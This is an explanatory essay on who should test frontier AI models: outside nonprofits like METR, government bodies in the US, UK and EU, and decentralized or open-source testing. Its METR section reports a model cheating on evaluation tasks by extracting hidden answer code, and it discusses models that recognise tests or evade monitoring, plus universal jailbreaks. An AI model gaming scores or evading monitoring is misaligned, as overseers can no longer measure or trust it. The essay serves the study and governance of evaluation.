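# Third-party and decentralized AI evaluation as an alternative to government testing

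## What AI evaluation is and who carries it out

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, run evaluations before they release a model and publish the results in a long report called a system card. Government bodies also run evaluations, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. So do nonprofits, university researchers, hired specialists and volunteers.

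Evaluation results affect whether a company releases a model, who may use it and how tightly the company guards it, so it matters who does the testing. Some people want a government agency to do it. Others distrust this and would rather spread the work among many testers outside governments and AI companies. They favour open benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), bounties for people who report flaws, and legal protection for outside researchers. Much of this disagreement depends on practical details of how a test works, which are easiest to see in a single example.

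### One test, from question to published result

In June 2026, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, to find out whether it could do enough software and research work on its own to automate AI research. Nobody can measure that directly, so METR uses the model's time horizon as a proxy. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which a model succeeds half the time.

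According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of most of its tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. For a few tasks without reliable human times, METR relies on expert estimates.

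Then staff set up access to the model and connect it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. They adjust the scaffold on a small practice set so that the model does not fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. They then do six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need fixing. Automated checks and staff flag runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring, and several human reviewers decide the final scores. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success *p*(*t*) on a task that takes a human expert time *t*. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) = 0.5.

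METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating runs as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers the test suite unreliable above 16 hours and did not treat any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

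METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but it relies more on OpenAI's own figures than on the test METR had set out to run.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed and approved the text before METR published it. Two weeks later, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated the model below "High" for self-improvement and "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. The "High" threshold for self-improvement is lower than the one METR had addressed. OpenAI also decided which safeguards to add. In METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,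 Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and company practice

The time horizon is a test of capability, which measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best work. A test of behaviour examines what the model tends to do, for instance whether it deceives its user or oversteps its instructions. In a test of safeguards, testers try to get past protections such as the model's training to refuse and the classifiers that screen requests and answers.

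Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports evaluations of capability, behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour that, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It also tested the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent, and found no evidence of one of critical severity.

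Evaluation results are easy to misread. A model that scores badly on a dangerous task may lack the skill, or it may have refused. Anthropic therefore ran its test of covert influence campaigns on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Refusal rates can be misread too. In tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, a system that takes actions by itself, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. But Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the result describes the model rather than the product customers use.

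Behaviour is probably the hardest thing to test from outside, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, but found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR concluded that a future model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, since training might have taught it to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or has learned to evade monitoring, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

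Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some risk comes from models a company uses internally and never releases, from weak information security and from how its managers make safety decisions. Testing a released model does not assess these risks, which is one reason to review the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. They accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

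### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on the access the company provides. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access to the model into black-box (the tester sends inputs and reads outputs), grey-box (limited access to internals) and white-box (full access to internals). An earlier paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company trained and deployed the model.

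| What the tester gets | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary user can get harmful results today, though filters and usage limits hide what the underlying model could do |
| A programming interface (API) | How the model performs over large numbers of automated runs, and, if access comes before release, whether it has dangerous capabilities that the public does not yet have |
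| A model without safeguards | How far its capabilities reach once refusals and filters no longer mask them |
| Weights and internals | Whether it has latent abilities or hidden behaviours that questioning alone would miss |
| Training records and staff | What the model is likely to have learned, whether the developer's own tests were sound, and whether the company follows its stated safety procedures |

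In practice, evaluators get a mix of these kinds of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had API access, a version of the model without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. METR did not report having access to the weights.

The main argument for deeper access is that it reduces false negatives, which are dangerous abilities the tester misses. Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box result depends heavily on how well the tester chooses prompts. Some grey-box tools reduce that dependence. Log-probabilities show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, so a tester can use them to estimate how often a behaviour would occur without waiting to observe it. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on the tester's own data, can bring out harmful abilities that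 safety training has hidden.

Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, a dishonest one could misuse a version without safeguards, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can likely manage these risks by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

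### The kinds of tester

Developers run the first tests and have every level of access in the table, but they are evaluating their own work. Contractors bring skills that a developer lacks, such as biosecurity or offensive hacking, but the developer pays them and sets the task.

Nonprofits such as METR are more independent of AI companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and free usage from companies. A few outside groups have also begun to place staff inside AI companies as embedded evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR produced twelve in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. METR also tests closed models after release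 when it chooses to, but it needs the developer's consent to test anything beyond the public version.

Academics design many of the methods and benchmarks that other evaluators use, often with borrowed computing power. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing resources and the evaluation rules. Volunteers usually have access only to the public product, but their number and variety are useful because the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when many different people start probing a system. Government testers have the backing of the state, though what they are allowed to see and enforce varies considerably.

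That point about attacks after release comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, which divides outside assessments by what they do for the developer:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun its tests, examine whether they measure what they should, or follow the reasoning from results to the claim that a model is safe.
- Robustness work tests the same claims by other methods, which the assessor chooses. It includes adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as an attacker would.
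- Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer does not have, usually to build a test for the developer's internal use.

Each kind of evaluation can miss problems. Someone who reviews a test's design will not see errors that appear only when the test runs. Someone who reviews safety arguments sees the safeguards as the company intended them, which may differ from how they work in practice. Red teaming depends on the skill of the people doing it. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol falls mainly under robustness, and the Forum cites METR's methods as an example of that category.

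The division is useful, but it reflects a developer's view of the field. It assumes that the developer brings in the assessor and decides when and how deeply to test, so it leaves out volunteers who test a product without being asked. The Forum also excludes audits of company practice and wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues take nearly the opposite position and want auditors to see governance records and interview staff.

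### Access, independence and authority

Three measures help in comparing these testers. The first is access, which covers what an evaluator may see and use, from the public product to model weights, training records and staff, and for how long. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release, it had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of two earlier Claude models had one week. METR's standard time-horizon test takes one to two weeks, so a week leaves hardly any room to design a new test or rerun one that went wrong.

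Independence is an evaluator's freedom to choose tests, reach conclusions and publish them without pressure from anyone with a stake in the result. METR reported that OpenAI's review of its text on GPT-5.6 Sol changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. More access does not solve this problem and may make it worse. METR's evaluators saw a great deal of internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of what they had found most informative. They had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done this. Adan and colleagues add that an evaluator also needs the means to run and repeat its tests, and to keep operating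 over time. An evaluator that designs a test but depends on someone else's computers to run it is only partly independent.

Authority is the power to require a test or to make a company act on its result. METR had no authority over OpenAI. It could publish its view of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI could release the model regardless. A regulator that could forbid the release until the company fixed a flaw would have full authority. The US government came closer to this with the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first limited the release to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI called this a request, so it is evidence of the government's influence but does not establish a legal power to compel. The authority of outside assessors is even less settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026),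 a review of the field, found little consensus on how companies should disclose the results of outside evaluations or act on them.

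## What government testers can see, decide and enforce

Government testers in the United States and the United Kingdom lack the same authority that METR lacked over GPT-5.6 Sol, because they get frontier models with the developers' consent, much as METR does. The European Union has backed evaluation with legal powers, though its officials could enforce them only from August 2026.

| Body | Legal basis | How it gets models | What it may compel |
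|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | A decision of the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements, and downloads of open-weight models | Nothing |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Voluntary agreements, and downloads of open-weight models | Nothing |
| AI Office (EU) | A decision of the European Commission, with powers from the AI Act | Requests backed by law | Documents, access to models and corrective measures, with fines for refusal |

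### The United States

The Biden administration set up CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so CAISI cannot order them to hand over models. Congress also gave it a small budget of up to $10 million for 2024.

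CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting or cover other frontier developers. In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with three more developers, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes a plan to test their models in classified environments.

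A month later President Trump gave the security agencies the leading role and NIST only a consulting one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

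The executive order's 30-day review period is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and twice as long as METR had for Claude Opus 5.5. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that companies don't have to take part, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

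Outsiders have little information with which to judge the scheme. When the administration finalised the tests in August, a White House official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results, Rozen (2026) wrote in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies also agreed to a voluntary accord on standards later that month.

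The US government can force AI developers to act, but its powers to do so come from other areas of law. In June 2026 officials used export controls to order Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). By 1 July the government had agreed to lift the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

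The export order used far more authority than CAISI has ever had. It was about foreign users, but it also took the models away from Americans. Export law does not require officials to publish a test result justifying such an order, or to say what a developer must fix to have it lifted.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's institute has more money and a more settled place in government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it and, in February 2025, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

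The UK and US AI safety institutes have no statutory right to access developers' models. Developers cooperate partly because they get free testing from specialists. In late 2024, for instance, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. But a developer that dislikes the terms or the findings can withhold its next model.

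### The European Union

The European Commission established its AI Office in January 2024, and the office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Its powers come from the EU's AI Act (2024), which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find.

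The Commission enforces these duties in stages. Article 91 lets it demand documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer for violations, including refusing access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

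Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office has both access and authority on paper, but its powers are still new. They apply mainly to models that companies place on the EU market, so they less clearly cover the internal use that worries Brundage and colleagues. The AI Office also needs people who can run difficult tests, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety.

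Article 92 also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A nonprofit could then choose and run the tests while the Commission used its power to demand access, a power neither METR nor CAISI has.

### What government evaluations have found

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and several of its most detailed public reports cover Chinese open-weight models. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), staff ran the model on rented cloud hardware and tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

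CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five domains equal weight. It then scaled them so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task.

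DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means its odds of success on a given task were roughly 12 times higher. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, whereas DeepSeek had reported results level with those of models only two months old.

The choice of benchmark accounts for much of this disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out errors in its setup. These precautions make the finding fairly convincing. The main reservation is that outsiders can't check PortBench because it is private, although keeping it private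 also stops developers from training on it.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures whether it can build a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2%. The agencies did not name the US models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison exactly.

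The agencies also ran a simulated attack on a company network. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks, and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts probably understate the gap. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They could warn defenders, but they could not recall a model that anyone can download.

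The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Models completed about half of the cyber tasks that the institute rates as apprentice level, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its red team found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Measuring trends like this requires repeated access to many companies' models, which no single developer has.

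### Secrets that only a state holds

The strongest case for government testing concerns weapons. A tester may need facts that governments keep secret to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device or an engineered pathogen is correct. In the memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, who are associated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, note that some private staff can get security clearances. But they think large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas of national security.

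The US has tried to bring this knowledge together in TRAINS, a task force that CAISI oversees, with members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. Government experts can also pass on some of what they know without revealing the secrets behind it. In 2025 Anthropic said that the US nuclear weapons agency had given it a list of warning signs, classified at a level that the agency could share, and that it had used the list to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons.

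Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances, because many biological tests check only whether a model can explain a method or help when an experiment goes wrong.

Secrecy also makes outside review difficult. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on AI developers for money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would provide a technical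 check on the NSA but little political oversight.

### How independent the state is

Government testers do not need AI companies' money, but they answer to politicians whose priorities change. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him complaining that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The practical change was smaller than his remarks suggest. CAISI kept testing models, and MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, described the core mission as unchanged.

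Around the time of the June 2026 executive order, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarised by Gizmodo. CAISI was to continue testing internally. In July its director resigned after three months in the job and the head of NIST took over as acting director, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST did publish the Kimi K3 assessment two days after Bennet's report, but a few officials had apparently interrupted the country's main public source of government AI evaluations without changing any law.

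Politics can also affect what a government chooses to measure. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included a "CCP alignment score" for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Its first report on DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, presented the growing use of Chinese models as a concern in itself. The US government has a legitimate interest in both subjects, but it is also China's competitor. To its credit, CAISI has also published results favourable to a Chinese model, finding DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks.

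The conflict of interest is sharpest in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that limits the use of its products in defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld a second, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

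Throughout the dispute, the government was also Anthropic's customer. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The NSA was therefore using Anthropic's models and was also responsible for deciding which of them were dangerous enough for special treatment, while its parent department was fighting Anthropic in court. There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced a test result. But the benchmarks are classified, so the public could not tell if it had, and a developer in Anthropic's position has good reason to be wary of voluntarily handing over an unreleased model.

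### The case for keeping public testing

Some defenders of government testing accept much of this but draw the opposite conclusion. After CAISI reportedly had to stop publishing, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to reverse course. In his letter, in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that public and private testing complement each other. He writes that CAISI's published findings help outside researchers and benchmark developers do better work, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd also supports the NSA's role and wants it to work with CAISI. His case for publication is strong, but it would not prevent a future official from stopping CAISI from publishing.

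The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, is more pessimistic. It argues that the administration has gutted and politicised the agencies that must now do the testing, and that its new openness to AI safeguards will not by itself repair them. This criticism concerns the agencies' present condition, so rebuilding them would address it as well as replacing them would. The British institute kept its staff and purpose largely intact through a change of governing party, which shows that the instability seen in America is not inevitable.

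Defenders of government testing can also point out that the alternatives have their own conflicts of interest. Companies want favourable results. Outside evaluators who rely on companies for repeat business have a reason to keep them happy, as Thurnherr and colleagues observe. On this view, each test should go to the body whose conflicts matter least for it.

### Deciding who should develop a test

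Thurnherr and colleagues offer a method for deciding who should develop evaluations, meaning who should design the questions, tasks and scoring. They acknowledge that this work is hard to separate from running a test and interpreting the result. Their memo compares four approaches and uses "AI safety institutes" for bodies like CAISI and its British counterpart.

| Approach | Advantages | Drawbacks |
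|---|---|---|
| An institute develops the test itself | Security, independence from companies, access to classified information | Expensive, and does nothing to build up outside evaluators |
| An institute works jointly with contractors | Specialist skills, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive, and takes effort to coordinate |
| Institutes or companies fund third parties | More evaluators, replication, room for experiment | Weaker quality control and public accountability |
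| AI companies develop the test | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest, weaker oversight |

Eight criteria guide the choice. Four concern the risk: the expertise it calls for, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the test is, and how much it matters that the test's developer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the access to models it requires, its cost, the technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else could verify that the test works.

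The paper applies these in two steps. The first is to identify who is capable of developing the test, which usually depends on skills, clearances, access and money. The second is to determine which of them would be quickest and which are independent enough given the stakes. A body with a conflict of interest can still qualify if a government could readily detect a bad test.

The memo assigns governments the task of testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon, because developing that test may require classified information and deep access to the model. Testing whether a model helps novices use unclassified biology takes subject expertise but little secrecy, and because a model might help in many ways, several teams are likely to cover more of them than one. For this second kind of test, the memo proposes that governments fund several third parties and perhaps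 also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

The memo also supports outside testing for cyber misuse when testers need only black-box access, because much of the expertise lies outside government and most of the information is not classified. Executive Order 14409 instead places the benchmarking of cyber capabilities in a classified process under the NSA. The NSA may well know of attack methods that justify keeping some of those tests secret, but outsiders could do a good share of the work under the memo's criteria.

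The framework is weakest in its treatment of independence. It counts government institutes as independent of AI companies, which is fair, but has no criterion for a government with its own quarrel with a developer or its own reasons to suppress a result. The authors do worry about a related danger, that budget cuts could make an institute a "single point of failure", and recommend that governments help build a varied group of outside evaluators with several sources of funding. They also suggest that a public body negotiate access to models for these evaluators, so that they depend less on contracts with the companies they test.

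## Why defensive accelerationists and open-source advocates prefer many testers

Thurnherr and colleagues want several evaluators partly in case one institute loses its funding. Others want them because they distrust any single body with power over AI. The best-known version of this view comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, a blockchain that thousands of computers run without a central operator. He calls his philosophy d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, without giving more power to a central authority.

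### What Buterin fears

Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, objects to plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it well. Rulers have always needed many people to watch and control a population, and he worries that AI will remove this limit. OpenAI at the time served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar technology could let a five-person board control a country. In a 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he described how the Russian authorities let a protest happen, use facial recognition to identify the participants, and visit them at home later.

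Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that central authorities make mistakes that spread to everyone who relies on them. He writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk" and uses Covid as his example. He thinks government-funded research may have started the pandemic, though this is disputed. He also notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. That delay is a good analogy for AI testing, because if everyone relies on one tester, nobody is in a position to notice what it has missed.

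Buterin expects any government that passes an AI safety law to exempt its own military, and he considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. In an essay on the balance of power, Buterin (2026) argues that a government should set the rules of the game and not play in it. By that standard, the NSA is badly placed to test Anthropic's models because it also uses them.

Buterin distrusts companies for much the same reasons. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which safety-minded companies race ahead of their rivals and use the lead to make their AI safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as an open bid for dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys build the dangerous technology first. He was also scathing about OpenAI's nonprofit board, which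 tried to fire Sam Altman in 2023 based on secret information and wouldn't explain itself until employees threatened to quit. Because that board was supposed to be a check on the company, the episode is also a warning for outside overseers.

Buterin also ran nine online polls on whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone or let one group monopolise it with a ten-year head start. The groups included companies, governments and international bodies. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small and had self-selected respondents, so they are weak evidence about the general public.

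### What he proposes, and what others infer

Buterin's principles suggest that he would prefer many testers to one agency, but this is an inference, because neither of his two main d/acc essays proposes independent evaluators for AI models. In his clearest statement about evaluation, he favoured a government's approach, telling 80,000 Hours that the UK had avoided a lot of pitfalls by learning to evaluate models before it regulated them much. He thought the government would then be able to act sensibly at a critical moment, without having lost public support by raising false alarms.

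AI safety researchers objected that d/acc would take decades, while dangerous AI might arrive within a few years. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay and proposed two policies in response. Of the two, he prefers legal liability. He would start with users, since they decide what an AI does, but he accepts that some users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

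The other policy is a "soft pause" on hardware, which he would support only if convinced that liability was too weak. The world would develop the ability to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he still preferred this to Senator Sanders' proposal to halt AI data centres.

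Both policies require someone to gather evidence. A court needs to know what a model did and whether its developer took reasonable care. The international bodies need to recognise the warning signs that would justify a pause, and Buterin doesn't specify who would look for them. Independent evaluators could look for them, but so could the British institute he praised. His newest essay also supports open access to models, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

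### The open-source case

Open-source advocates draw on software security, where outsiders who can read a program's code often find flaws its developers missed. In October 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They wanted openness partly so that independent researchers could study risks and regulators could get better tools for monitoring large AI systems.

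The statement is short and gives little evidence that the lesson from software carries over to AI. A programmer who finds a bug in open code can usually send in a fix, but a researcher who finds that a model will help with a dangerous task has no equally simple way to repair its billions of parameters. People who have already downloaded the model may also never replace it.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, is more concerned about concentrated power. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to proposals to license the developers of the most capable models. Howard regards a model as a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. He argued that strict licensing would therefore leave full access to a few large companies and governments, which would have an enormous advantage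 over everyone else if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing expect. He would rather regulate harmful uses.

Other groups have worked to make outside research practical. In 2023, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, released Pythia, a set of 16 models with public training data and 154 checkpoints each. Checkpoints are copies saved during training, and they let researchers trace when a model picked up a particular behaviour. Irene Solaiman, who worked on policy at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, described a range of release options in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), from fully closed systems through APIs to downloadable and fully open models. More open releases let more people audit a model but give the developer less control over misuse.

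### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support many of the same policies as Buterin but reject much of the fear behind his position. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at around 8 or 9%. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, a powerful technology that changed society over decades as organisations learned to use it. They don't think superintelligence is a useful basis for policy.

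Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover, and they oppose trying to stop AI capabilities from spreading. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few developers creates single points of failure. They also favor having several regulators with overlapping roles.

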